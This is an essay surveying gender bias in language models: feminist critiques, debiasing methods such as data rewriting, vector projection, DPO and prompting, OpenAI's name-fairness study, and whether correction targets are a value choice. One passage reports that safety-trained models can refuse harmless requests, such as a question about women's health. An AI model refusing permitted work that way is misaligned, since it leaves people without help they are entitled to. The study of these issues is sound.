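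The argument depends on how often companies retrain their models. In 2021, Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain often enough. But in studies published in 2026, researchers tested three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained each one from scratch, but an assistant's behavior clearly doesn't stay fixed for years. The findings that favor women, described earlier, also fit poorly with a model locked into old views.

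Supporters can reply that a new model may still learn from a lot of old text, because of the repeated crawls and outdated Wikipedia copies described earlier. Bender and colleagues also foresaw that further training might update a model, but warned that somebody would have to choose suitable text and check that the training had worked. When companies train new models often, value lock depends more on which text they choose than on whether they can afford to retrain.

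A harder objection is that keeping a model up to date with society's views is good only if those views are improving. Bender and colleagues describe the locked-in views as "older, less-inclusive", which assumes that newer views will be more inclusive. If public opinion turned against women surgeons, a perfectly updated model would reflect the change, and a locked one would be preferable. So besides pointing to value lock, critics need a reason to think the newer norm is better.

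### Power over data

D'Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *Data Feminism*, ask who does data science, for whom, and in whose interests. In *Why Data Science Needs Feminism*, an extract from the book, they argue that recording people has long been a way of gaining power over them, with examples including colonial counts of Indigenous populations and the logs of slave ships. One of their principles, which *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024) reprints in full, is that data are "the products of unequal social relations" and never neutral. Another is to make the labor behind data visible. For a language model, that would include the work of the people who grade its replies in post-training.

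From this point of view, it is revealing that no company appears to have published data on which greetings its assistant uses in letters. Each woman who receives such letters sees only her own mail, so she can't measure the overall pattern. The companies could, and they decide whether it is worth measuring.

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues criticize researchers on similar grounds. They surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that the reasons given for the research were often vague and inconsistent, and that the measurements matched those reasons poorly. To call something bias is to say that it is wrong, so they ask researchers to state which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

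The surgeon's letter shows how testers can agree about every fact and still report different amounts of bias. In a hypothetical case, a model writes to 100 unnamed surgeons, 15 of them women, and opens every letter with "Dear Sir". A tester who thinks the harm falls on women who receive the wrong greeting will count 15 errors, while one who thinks the harm lies in presenting surgeons as men will count 100. If the model switched to "Dear Madam" for everyone, the first tester would count 85 errors or none, depending on whether she included men. A follower of Frye would still count 100.

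The usual objection is that knowing who has power doesn't establish who is right. An all-male team could still design a good test of greetings. Letting women surgeons decide wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either, because they disagree. Some in Britain go by "Miss" even when married, although many feminists have campaigned against that title.

D'Ignazio and Klein's argument requires only that the people affected know about problems the designers would never think to test for, such as a surgeon's preference for "Miss", not that they are always right. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) puts this idea into practice with workshops where participants help label data. It notes that few earlier projects examined the difficulties of doing this, so there is little evidence so far on how well the approach works.

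### Gender as something language produces

The philosopher Judith Butler questions the common assumption that a person's body makes them permanently either a man or a woman, which the other accounts mostly don't challenge. In *Gender Trouble* (1990), Butler argues that people produce gender by repeatedly acting and speaking in certain ways, and that language limits which genders people can imagine. Even dividing bodies into two sexes requires deciding whether to go by anatomy, chromosomes or hormones, which don't always match.

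On this view, "Dear Sir" misdescribes one surgeon and is also one of many small acts that keep people associating surgeons with men and treating "Sir" and "Madam" as the only choices. "Dear Madam" would counter the association with men but would still treat those two titles as the only choices.

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) based an experiment on this theory in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, the Oxford study behind Hafner's article on how models define women. They tested 16 pretrained models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans. The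 sentences covered ten sex characteristics, five conventionally male, such as a prostate, and five conventionally female, such as a uterus.

Their clearest measure compares the same ending after two matched sentences. For an ending g, it is

D(g) = log P(g | estrogen) − log P(g | testosterone)

The value is positive when the ending is more probable with estrogen and negative when it is more probable with testosterone. Because both sides have the same ending, the measure does not penalize rare words. In most comparisons, "a man" was more probable after the male characteristic and "a woman" after the female one, and this pattern was more consistent in larger models. The other five endings showed no consistent pattern.

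A second score shows how strongly each model preferred the conventional pairings overall. In simplified form, it is

score = average log P(conventional endings) − average log P(other endings)

(The formula in the paper adds the log probability of one conventional ending and subtracts those of six others, which would give a positive score even to a model that rated all seven alike. The reported scores are far too small to have come from that formula, so the researchers presumably compared averages.)

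All 16 models scored above zero, from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, one of the largest. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89. Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on different text, which could explain part of the correlation. But within each of the five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest, so size itself probably matters.

Hafner and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models conflate sex and gender more strongly. A less troubling explanation is that larger models predict text more accurately, and most writers who mention someone with a prostate do mean a man. Both explanations can be true, because if the text conflates sex and gender, a model that predicts it better will conflate them too.

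No model ever gave one of the rarer gender words the highest probability as an ending. In the earlier comparison with random words, which used 47 nouns, the largest T5 model consistently gave all five of these gender words a lower probability than the typical noun, and Mixtral did so for three. Hafner and colleagues infer that some models had not learned that these words describe people.

In another test, the models completed sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with each of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the five rarer terms made mental illnesses more likely than physical ones. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't compare it with medical statistics. It could reflect prejudice, text about real distress, or both. Some individual associations are probably noise. GPT-2 linked "coronavirus" more closely with men than with genderqueer people,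 but its training text ends in 2017, before Covid-19.

The audit covers only English and only pretrained models, but its criticism of other research applies more widely. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey by Devinney and colleagues of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which treated gender as binary. Only 7% defined gender in a way that included transgender or nonbinary people, and more than half of those didn't apply that definition in their analysis.

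The strongest objection to Butler is that bodies don't depend on words. The surgeon doesn't become a man because letters to her begin "Dear Sir", and a person whom everyone calls "Madam" can still get prostate cancer. The philosopher Sally Haslanger uses the term "discursive constructivism" for the view that something is the way it is largely because of what people say about it, and she argues that this view fails as a general account of reality. The objection applies more clearly to Spender than to Butler, but it also applies to any strong reading of Butler.

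Butler's defenders reply that they accept that bodies exist but deny that bodies fall into exactly two groups without anyone deciding where to draw the line. Hafner's example is a woman with polycystic ovary syndrome, who may have raised testosterone. This is a good answer to the testosterone sentence, because women's bodies also produce testosterone, so "a man" is only a guess. It works less well for the sentence about XY chromosomes, where "a man" is right for the great majority of people with them.

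### Which woman?

Intersectional critics object to treating "woman" as a single category. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) traces intersectionality to Black feminism and the legal theory of Kimberlé Crenshaw. One of Crenshaw's examples was a 1976 case in which an American court rejected a sex-discrimination claim by Black women against General Motors because the company had hired women, even though those women were white.

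Replacing "Dear Sir" with "Dear Ms Carter" might solve the problem for a white female surgeon, but a letter to a Black female surgeon might still use only her first name, as the Alabama prosecutor did with Mary Hamilton, or describe her as a nurse. A test that compares only "Helen Carter" with "David Carter" would not reveal this, because it varies gender but not race.

Suppose that a model leaves out the title in 2% of letters to white men, 6% to white women, 5% to Black men and 20% to Black women (invented figures). If the effects of gender and race simply added up, the rate for Black women would be

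6% + 5% − 2% = 9%

The actual rate is 11 points higher. If nine in ten of the women in the test are white, the overall rate for women is 7.4%, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot detect the 20% rate. Bender and colleagues cite studies of four early models, including BERT and GPT-2, that found more bias against people in two disadvantaged groups than the separate biases would predict.

A practical objection is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Three genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two categories of disability already make 120 combinations, so a test of 500 letters would have about four letters for each. Any of these groups could be divided further.

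One answer is to test the combinations that have a known history of mistreatment, which requires local knowledge. Bender and colleagues point out that auditors have to decide in advance which categories matter, and that most start from those in American law. An auditor in India who started from those categories might leave out caste.

*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) argues instead that intersectionality is a study of power relations rather than a method for making smaller groups. The title refers to the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's "matrix of domination", which separates the structural, disciplinary, cultural and interpersonal ways power works. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a language model's answers on political issues, notes that D'Ignazio and Klein use the same matrix. In the surgeon's case, the four might be medical school admissions, the hospital's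 letter templates, television dramas about surgeons and the patient's letter, which is the only one a better greeting would change.

The field guide quotes the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who would replace questions about fairness with "How is AI shifting power?" This question is too broad to answer with an error rate. It is also much harder to test, because its supporters rarely specify what result would show that a model had not shifted power.

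### Disputes among feminists

Supporters of gender-neutral words and supporters of words that make women visible also disagree about greetings. Frye's argument favors leaving gender out, but typing "Dear Madam" to a surgeon reminds a secretary that some surgeons are women. The encyclopedia cites a 2023 paper by Pulijana and Stevens that accepts both sides' points about words like "manageress".

Feminists disagree more sharply about sex. Some hold that sex is a material fact and that language should name it. The British philosopher Kathleen Stock defends a version of this view in *Material Girls* (2021), arguing that biological sex matters in areas such as medicine and sport. On this view, employers discriminate against women partly because women can become pregnant, and nobody can record or fight that discrimination without a word for female people. The same view holds that "Dear Sir" is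 wrong for a female surgeon because she is female, and that a model that stopped associating "uterus" with "woman" would become less accurate.

Bolukbasi and colleagues, some of the first researchers to correct gender bias, made a similar distinction in 2016. They removed the association between women and "homemaker" from a set of word vectors, which they considered a stereotype, but deliberately kept the one that pairs "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer, which they considered appropriate. Hafner and colleagues criticize this choice because it implies that nobody with ovaries can be "he". A feminist who agrees with Stock would probably say the choice was right.

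Trans-inclusive feminists reply that defining women by their bodies excludes trans women. It can also hurt other women, such as those who can't conceive, if people treat the ability to have children as part of being a woman. They add that medical advice can name the organ. "Anyone with a prostate" includes a trans woman who might ignore a leaflet addressed to men. Their opponents answer that such wording can confuse people who don't know the names of their organs, and that it removes the word "women" from subjects such as childbirth, where women most need it.

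Some philosophers try to defuse the argument by proposing that "woman" has more than one meaning, or that its meaning varies with the context. An assistant could then use it one way in a leaflet about pregnancy and another way in a letter. But this doesn't settle which meaning should apply when the two sides disagree about the word's use in a single text, such as a law or a hospital form.

The letter to the surgeon is an easier case. If the assistant knows which title she uses, it can use that title. If she were a trans woman, some feminists who define women by sex would object, while others who share that definition would use her title as a courtesy. When the assistant knows nothing about the surgeon, a greeting without a gendered title avoids the dispute.

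### Ordinary usage and evidence of harm

Critics from outside these debates think feminists find oppression in ordinary usage. McCawley compared language reform to urban renewal, in which people who dislike a city tear parts of it down without understanding how it works. Lakoff had some sympathy with this view. She ridiculed proposals to rename history "her-story" and hurricanes "himicanes", and feared they would discredit more serious complaints.

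Taken together, the feminist accounts leave a letter writer few safe options. "Dear Sir" excludes women, "Dear Madam" singles them out, "Dear Sir or Madam" puts them second and leaves out nonbinary people, and a neutral greeting may still bring a man to mind. A theory that condemned all four would be useless as advice, but no single critic makes all these complaints. Lakoff gave reformers a sensible way to choose among them, which is to concentrate on usage that demeans people and leave mere differences in grammar alone.

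McCawley wanted writers to use "he" for everyone, including teachers and nurses, so that the pronoun would gradually lose its male meaning, an idea he took from the libertarian writer Harry Browne. He thought "he or she" was worse because it implies that women are included only when someone mentions them. The 2008 experiment is evidence against his prediction, because its French readers still thought of men when they read the masculine plural, despite its long use for mixed groups.

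A more serious criticism is that there is little evidence that biased output harms anyone. Experiments do show that masculine generics bring men to mind more readily. According to the encyclopedia, some psychologists criticized this research in 1983, and a 1990 study addressed their criticisms. The experiments used text written by people, but readers would presumably react the same way to the same words from a model. It is much less clear whether such text has later effects, such as a girl losing interest in surgery after reading it.

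Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, come closer to studying the effects of AI output. They first had ChatGPT write 160 short texts about experiences such as buying a car, going through college and applying for jobs. A quarter were about "a person", and the rest specified a man, a woman or a non-binary person. "Resilience" and "resilient" were common in all four groups. The men's stories concentrated on careers and presented some of the men as providers. The non-binary characters often had to deal with misgendering or campaign for inclusion, even in stories about buying a car, and one admired a vehicle as "a reflection of their fluid identity".

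The researchers then interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT's responses: nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Non-binary and transgender participants described some portrayals as condescending and stereotypical. ChatGPT had included non-binary characters as requested, so the complaint was about how it wrote them. Women noticed emotional and traditional portrayals of women, and men had fewer concerns. The interviews are evidence that some readers feel insulted or misrepresented. But the group was small and was discussing bias with researchers who were studying it, and the interviews don't show that the texts changed what anybody believed or did.

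There is less evidence of practical harm. Jia and colleagues found discriminatory medical choices in test tasks, not in the treatment of patients. Hafner and colleagues warn that a model that links gender-diverse people with mental illness could miss their physical illnesses. But they measured how models finish sentences and did not test diagnosis.

The letter to the surgeon misaddresses her and makes her patient look careless, whether or not the greeting has any wider effect. A critic who says that millions of such letters keep women out of surgery, or make other genders harder to imagine, is making a prediction about society that nobody appears to have tested with text from language models.

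## Methods of correction and what they leave behind

A developer who wants an assistant to stop writing "Dear Sir" to surgeons can change the text the model learns from, the numbers inside the model, the replies that post-training rewards, or the instructions sent with each request. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on small models. Their tests tend to measure something narrower than what a user would notice.

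### Choosing the training text

The simplest approach is to leave out the text that carries the unwanted norms. In the invented example of letters to unknown recipients, deleting every old letter would lower the probability of "Dear Sir" from 0.565 to 0.40. Real filters are cruder. The one described earlier removed text about gay and transgender people from C4 along with the rude words.

Direct tests of filtering by date are hard to find, but Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, come close to one. They trained BERT further on 379,000 abstracts of medical papers from 1965 to 1980. They then hid a pronoun in each of 50 later sentences about physicians, surgeons, doctors, practitioners and nurses, and had the model choose between forms of "he", "she" and "they". BERT chose "they" 40% of the time before the additional training and 4%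 of the time after it.

The drop from 20 sentences to 2 is too large to be due to chance. The age of the text explains only part of it, because PubMedBERT, a model trained on medical abstracts from all periods, chose "they" only 20% of the time. A developer could avoid the drop by discarding the old abstracts, but would also lose the medical information they contain.

### Rewriting it

Rewriting changes the pronouns in a text but keeps its medical content. Schaefer and Roberts used a large language model, Llama 3.1, to identify whom each pronoun referred to. They changed a pronoun to "they" only if it referred to someone identified by a job, and left patients' pronouns alone because a patient's sex can matter medically. This altered 1,400 abstracts, under 0.4% of the total. A version of BERT trained on the edited collection predicted "they" 70% of the time. Given a sentence beginning "Although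 a doctor may not be continually aware of it", it used "their", while the other three models used "his".

The new model chose "they" in every sentence about physicians and surgeons, but in only three of the ten about nurses. (The rates for the five jobs average 72%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) Schaefer and Roberts note that nurses appeared less often in the edited text, 64 times compared with 298 for physicians. But "practitioner" appeared only 68 times, and the model still chose "they" in 60% of the sentences about practitioners. The association between nurses and "she" may have been harder to change, though ten sentences per job are too few to tell.

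The test also counts every "they" as a success, even though the researchers themselves mention a sentence about a female surgeon and her partner in which "their" would hide what the sentence is about.

In an earlier study, *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) did the same for everyday English and reported their results in more detail. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns that mark gender with a prefix or suffix, such as "man-", "-man" or "-girl". "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "businessman" appeared 3,830 times and "businesswoman" 231 times. After removing surnames and false matches such as "ramen", and adding plurals, they had 692 words and chose one neutral replacement for each.

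Many of the replacements are sensible, such as "fire fighter" for "fireman", "assassin" for "hitman" and "performer" for "showgirl". Others change the meaning, such as "childish" for "boyish" and "extreme strategy" for "brinkmanship". "Churchmanship" becomes "chairpersonship", presumably by mistake.

They then assembled about 514,000 tokens of news, Wikipedia and other web text that had contained these words or words from an older list. In one version they replaced only the nouns. In the other they also changed "he" and "she" to "they". A sentence that began "He told newsmen at the scene" became "He told reporters at the scene" in the first version and "They told reporters at the scene" in the second, which reads as if several people were talking.

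Bartl and Leavy trained three small models further on each version, once for a single pass through the text and once for three passes, which produced four tuned versions of each model:

| Measure | GPT-2, before → after | PHI-1.5, before → after | RoBERTa-large, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowS-Pairs: stereotype preferred (50% is ideal) | 56.9% → 54.2–55.0% | 55.7% → 50.8–51.9% | 60.2% → 49.0–56.3% |
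| RedditBias: t-score (negative means stereotyped) | −1.28 → −2.01 to −0.77 | −1.83 → −2.72 to −2.06 | −0.50 → −2.62 to 0.22 |
| HONEST: hurtful completions about men and women | 14.0% → 10.1–12.4% | 7.9% → 8.4–12.3% | 3.5% → 1.2–4.4% |

The CrowS-Pairs scores improved in all 12 tuned versions, but some of the improvements are tiny. The gender part of the benchmark has 262 pairs, so GPT-2's best result reflects a change in seven pairs. A model with no preference could score from about 44% to 56% by chance, and PHI-1.5 was already in that range before tuning.

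Results on RedditBias contradict those on CrowS-Pairs. RedditBias takes stereotyped sentences from Reddit, swaps the gender and compares how well the model predicts each sentence before and after the swap. By this measure, 10 of the 12 tuned models were more stereotyped than the model they came from. Six of them showed statistically significant bias, which none of the three original models had.

Bartl and Leavy report an overall reduction in stereotyping, while acknowledging that scores on RedditBias did not improve for every model. It would be fairer to say that the result depends on the test. They did not check whether tuning made the models worse at anything else.

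A later study hints that the tuning did have some effect. Bartl and colleagues tested what follows a neutral noun such as "athletes", and they included the GPT-2 tuned on neutral text. It was the only one of the six English models whose results did not fit the general pattern, though that does not necessarily mean it was less biased.

### Removing a "gender direction"

The best-known attempt to edit a model's internal numbers dates from 2016 and concerned word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that pairs such as "he" and "she" differ in roughly the same direction. If g is a vector of length 1 pointing that way, and v is the vector of a word that ought to be neutral, then

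v′ = v − (v · g) g

has no component along g. Suppose that "nurse" scores 0.30 on this direction, "receptionist" 0.25 and "engineer" −0.20 (invented figures). After the subtraction all three score 0. A further step places each neutral word at equal distances from both members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Somebody, or some program, first has to decide which words ought to be neutral.

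In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that the gender associations could still be recovered after correction. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist", because the two words are used in similar ways otherwise. A program can therefore identify the words that used to be closer to "she" by looking at their neighbors.

In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, a companion to their work on tuning, Bartl and Leavy compared removing the gender direction from word vectors with rewriting the training text. They trained one set of vectors on 250 million tokens of ordinary text and another on the same text with gendered pronouns and nouns replaced by neutral ones. They made a third set by removing the gender direction from the first.

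| Test | Ordinary text | Neutral text | Direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men's names with careers, women's with family: raw gap | 1.28 | 1.06 | about 0 |
| The same test: effect size d | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Sorting male- and female-leaning words without labels | 66% | 64% | 93% |
| Sorting them after training on labeled examples | 98% | 96% | 100% |

Removing the direction almost eliminated the raw gap, but d, which reflects the gap's consistency rather than its size, hardly changed. The men's names must still have been closer to the career words, but by a tiny amount. Sorting the words by gender without labels also became much easier, which Bartl and Leavy take as a sign that gender is spread through the vectors in a more complicated way than one direction can capture.

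Neutral text had weaker effects but did not make the words easier to sort. It also barely reduced accuracy, lowering scores on two standard tests of word similarity by at most 0.01. The bigger drawback was that these vectors had no entries for "he" or "she", because the rewriting had removed both words. That would be unacceptable in an assistant, which sometimes has to write about a particular woman.

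For race, strengthening a model's representation of the attribute has worked better than weakening it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training made models more biased in word-association tasks. When the context was ambiguous, the post-trained models did not represent race in their early layers, the first stages of processing, and the researchers think this kept the safety training from taking effect. Steering those layers to represent race more strongly reduced the bias.

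If gender works the same way, deleting it from a model's internal numbers could make matters worse. But it is very uncertain whether gender does work this way, because in the bedtime-story experiment described earlier, swapping the internal numbers for "son" and "daughter" changed the stories no more than a random swap did.

### Post-training on preferred replies

Most assistants get their manners from training on comparisons between replies. In one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a request x, a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l. If π is the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy of the original, the quantity to minimize is

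L = −log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so L is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Dear Doctor" and halves that of "Dear Sir", then with β = 1 the quantity in brackets is log 4, σ is 0.8 and L falls to 0.22. The formula covers only the pairs that somebody put in the data, and nothing guarantees that a lesson about greetings will carry over to bedtime stories.

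In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a model to rewrite biased Chinese sentences. People wrote the preferred versions, and GPT-4 produced the rejected ones, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning or did both. The method won a competition and raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.218 to 0.286. GPT-4o scored 0.259 without special training.

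These scores measure how many words and phrases a rewrite shares with a human one, not how biased it is. A rewrite could therefore score well while keeping the stereotype, if the rest matches the human version, and a good rewrite could score badly because it is worded differently. Cheng and colleagues also tried existing preference data from the BiasDPO project, which raised the score only to 0.223. They attribute this to a mismatch between that data and their task.

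*A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that further training helped models correct a bias once someone had identified it, but the models did not unlearn the bias. They consistently did worst on gender, with results up to 30% worse than for other kinds of bias.

Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 is the most informative on ordinary post-training. They asked versions of the model from four points in its training to write about workers in 15 jobs, using prompts that did not state the workers' gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example replies, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. The margins of error overlap a good deal, so the increase from each stage to the next is less certain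 than the overall rise.

The model without post-training can't follow instructions, so it got a different prompt, a first-person description that broke off at the start of a story. Part of the first jump may come from this difference in prompts.

The gaps between jobs survived the rise. According to the researchers' statistical model, a carpenter's odds of being a woman are 0.006 times an artist's. If half of the artists were women before post-training, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that to 76%, while female carpenters would go from 0.6% to 1.8%. This calculation assumes the same shift for every job, as the statistical model does, but the most male-dominated jobs did in fact remain the least likely to get a female character. In the other jobs, each stage took the share of female characters further above women's share of the American workforce. (Gadhia and colleagues use the workforce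 as a reference point and don't claim that models should match it.)

The text used in the first stage doesn't explain the rise. It contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of the 15 jobs were mostly male.

Post-training had another side effect when the prompt did state the character's gender. Stories about men became much more varied in content at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and showed no clear gain after the later two. A reader would not notice this in a single story, but across a hundred, the women's lives would be more alike than the men's.

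### Instructions at the time of use

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. This can work well for vocabulary, as it did for GPT-3.5 and words like "congressperson", but it works less well for the gender of characters. Kazemi and colleagues found that their instructions to balance the cast overcorrected, and they concluded that instructions are "not a reliable mitigation". The male skew was larger in languages such as Hindi and Yoruba, so a developer who tests an instruction only in English is testing it where it is less needed.

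Models can also apply an instruction unevenly. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), the study of animal stories described earlier, cites research in which models revised text to be gender-inclusive and then explained their changes. In these explanations, inclusive wording was described as something for women or transgender people, not as the normal way to write about anyone. Such a model might remove gendered terms from a letter about a woman but leave "chairman" in a letter about a man.

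### Polite answers over old associations

Several researchers think assistants now show the pattern Gonen and Goldberg found in word vectors. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which compares seven kinds of task, cites work by Zhao and colleagues on this. They found that larger models showed less explicit bias but more implicit bias, and that post-training suppressed open stereotyping but left the associations intact. In Pikuliak's tests, models rejected stereotypes when asked about them but followed them when inventing characters, which fits this account.

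Gender stereotypes do not survive correction entirely intact. Post-training substantially changed OLMo 3's stories, even though the prompts did not ask directly about women. But the ranking of jobs by gender remained, with secretaries and nurses at one end and carpenters at the other. Similarly, removing the gender direction from the word vectors nearly eliminated the gap between men's and women's names, but men's names were still more closely associated with careers. A correction can change an average substantially without changing the underlying order, so a test that measures only the average will make the correction look successful.

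Choosing the opposite of a stereotype does not solve the problem either. *A Comprehensive Study* notes that some models avoid a stereotype by choosing the "anti-stereotype", which they could not do reliably without first learning the stereotype.

Correction may also make models too cautious. *Redirected, Not Removed* cites work by Röttger and colleagues on models that refuse harmless requests after safety training. In the case of gender, such a model could refuse to answer a harmless question about women's health.

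### OpenAI's study of names

The strongest evidence of success comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (15 October 2024) examined whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT often has the name, because people include it in drafts and the program can store it between conversations. The researchers compared replies to the same request under different names, such as John and Amanda. GPT-4o then judged, without seeing the names, whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Using a model as the judge let the researchers study patterns across millions of real requests without reading private conversations.

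The study found no difference in the overall quality of replies. Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased of the six models, and the newer ones stayed below 1% on every task. "Write a story" produced stereotypes more often than any other request. Some differences were harder to judge. For example, stories written for users with female-sounding names tended to have more female protagonists, which many of those users may like.

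For gender, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human ones more than 90% of the time. Even so, when the thing being counted occurs once in a thousand cases, a small rate of false alarms or misses could change the total considerably. OpenAI also acknowledges that the study was mainly in English, treated gender as binary, used common American names and covered only text. Newer models do better by this measure, but the comparison doesn't show which change in training caused the improvement.

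A rate of 0.1% is low for any one person, but if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent one request in which the name could matter, 1.2 million replies a week would be stereotyped. OpenAI accepts that rare patterns could be harmful in aggregate. It made the test part of its standard evaluations and still includes a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

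The method detects only differences between users, and this limitation matters more than the rate. A model that wrote "Dear Sir" to every surgeon or made every nurse a woman, for John and Amanda alike, would get a perfect score. Names may also be a weak cue, since the drafts in the Johns Hopkins experiment changed with the phrasing but not with the names. OpenAI could extend its test to phrasing by varying it while keeping the name fixed.

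## Is correction a technical or a normative task?

A developer who can raise the share of women among the surgeons in a model's stories still has to decide what share to aim for. Some critics conclude that correction is a normative task, meaning that it depends on a view of how things ought to be. Others treat it as a technical task, in which the goal is clear and the developer has to find a way to reach it.

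The argument that correction is a normative task has three premises. Any correction needs a target, several targets are available, and nobody can tell from the data which one is right. If all three are true, somebody has to choose the target based on their values.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Who Should Be Generated?*. They had six leading models each create an American CEO 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the population. One could compare the results with either figure or with an even split, and one could also hold that invented characters needn't match any figure. The stories alone don't show which comparison to use, so they don't show whether the models did well or badly.

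### The argument about targets

A developer who aims for less bias still needs a target. Kazemi and colleagues could say that their instructions overcorrected only because they had a survey for comparison. With the CEOs, a developer without a target wouldn't know whether to add women or men.

Some corrections do not require a target percentage, though. If a user mentions that Helen Carter is her aunt and the model writes "Dear Mr Carter", the correction is to use the right title. Zheng and colleagues limit their argument to invented characters whose gender the prompt leaves open, and they accept that the gender of any one such character cannot be a mistake.

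Researchers already use different standards, which confirms the second premise. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) scores its corrected models on CrowS-Pairs and treats scores closer to 50 as better, so its target is an even split. WinoBias, another benchmark, uses labor statistics to class each job as stereotypically male or female, according to which gender held most of those jobs in the United States in 2017 (*Bias after Prompting*, 2025).

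Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, leave the target open and define bias as the distance from whichever one the developer picks. If p is the desired share of women or men in a job and q is the model's share, then

D = ½ [ p(women) log(p(women) / q(women)) + p(men) log(p(men) / q(men)) ]

D is zero when the model's output matches the target. Women made up 25.9% of American surgeons in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. A model that made half of its surgeons women would score 0 against an equal target and 0.061 against the workforce. A model that made 25.9% of them women would score 0.066 against the equal target and 0 against the workforce.

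Shrestha and Srinivasan found this reversal in practice. Llama and Qwen assistants showed no bias when measured against an equal gender split, but notable bias when measured against the workforce. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because for these models they used the prediction error for a whole sentence, which one gendered word barely changes. If an eight-token sentence were three times as probable with "he" as with "she", and the error is an average per token, the measure would give a split of about 53% to 47%.

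Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of target also mattered a great deal for race, religion and sexual orientation. When they replaced population shares with equal shares for every category and kept the models' output the same, about 13% to 40% of the comparisons changed classification, depending on how large a gap they tolerated.

The third premise applies David Hume's point that a description of how things are doesn't by itself imply how they ought to be. Labor statistics describe who works as a surgeon, but they support a target only for someone who has already decided that invented surgeons should resemble real ones. Zheng and colleagues accept that decision for simulating a workforce or reconstructing a period. They reject it as a default for other stories because the make-up of a profession partly results from discrimination and barriers to entry. For stories set in the present,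 they instead use the population share because they hold that everyone living in a country should count equally as a possible character, which they admit is also a premise.

Nearly everybody values truth, but that is a weaker reason to default to an occupation's real gender ratio in a single story than in a large set of texts. An invented surgeon is not a claim about the world, and most readers see only one story. But if a publisher orders 500 short cases for medical students, the students may form an impression of the profession from the whole set.

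The data can also narrow the choice without settling it. Each of the three figures for CEOs is far below 77%. A model equally likely to write a man or a woman would produce 23 or more women in 30 stories less than 0.3% of the time. Anyone who defends the models' output therefore needs a target that deliberately compensates for past imbalance, and has to say by how much. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in another experiment that models' guesses about gender in various jobs were closer to real shares than to an even split, but tended to exaggerate the real imbalance, which is an error by either standard.

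### A story about a surgeon

Suppose users ask a model for a short story about an unnamed American surgeon, and the developer examines 100 of the replies. The developer might want the share of surgeons who are women to match the share in the training corpus, to match the share in the profession, or to be half. The developer might also prefer stories that don't state the surgeon's gender.

Even the share of women among surgeons varies with the source and the group counted. The BLS figure of 25.9% comes from a household survey that includes few surgeons. The Data USA page *Surgeons* gives 20.1% for 2024. If the story involves a knee replacement, the relevant figure may be 7.0%, the share of women among orthopedic surgeons in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). If the surgeon is still in training, it may be 50.8%,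 the share of women among general surgery trainees in the American Medical Association's *These physician specialties have the biggest gender imbalances*.

| Target | Women among 100 fictional surgeons |
| --- | --- |
| Share in the training corpus (invented figure) | 15 |
| Share in the profession, BLS, 2025 | 26 |
| Share in the profession, Data USA, 2024 | 20 |
| Orthopedic surgeons only, 2025 | 7 |
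| General surgery trainees, 2024–2025 | 51 |
| One half | 50 |
| No gender stated | 0, and no men |

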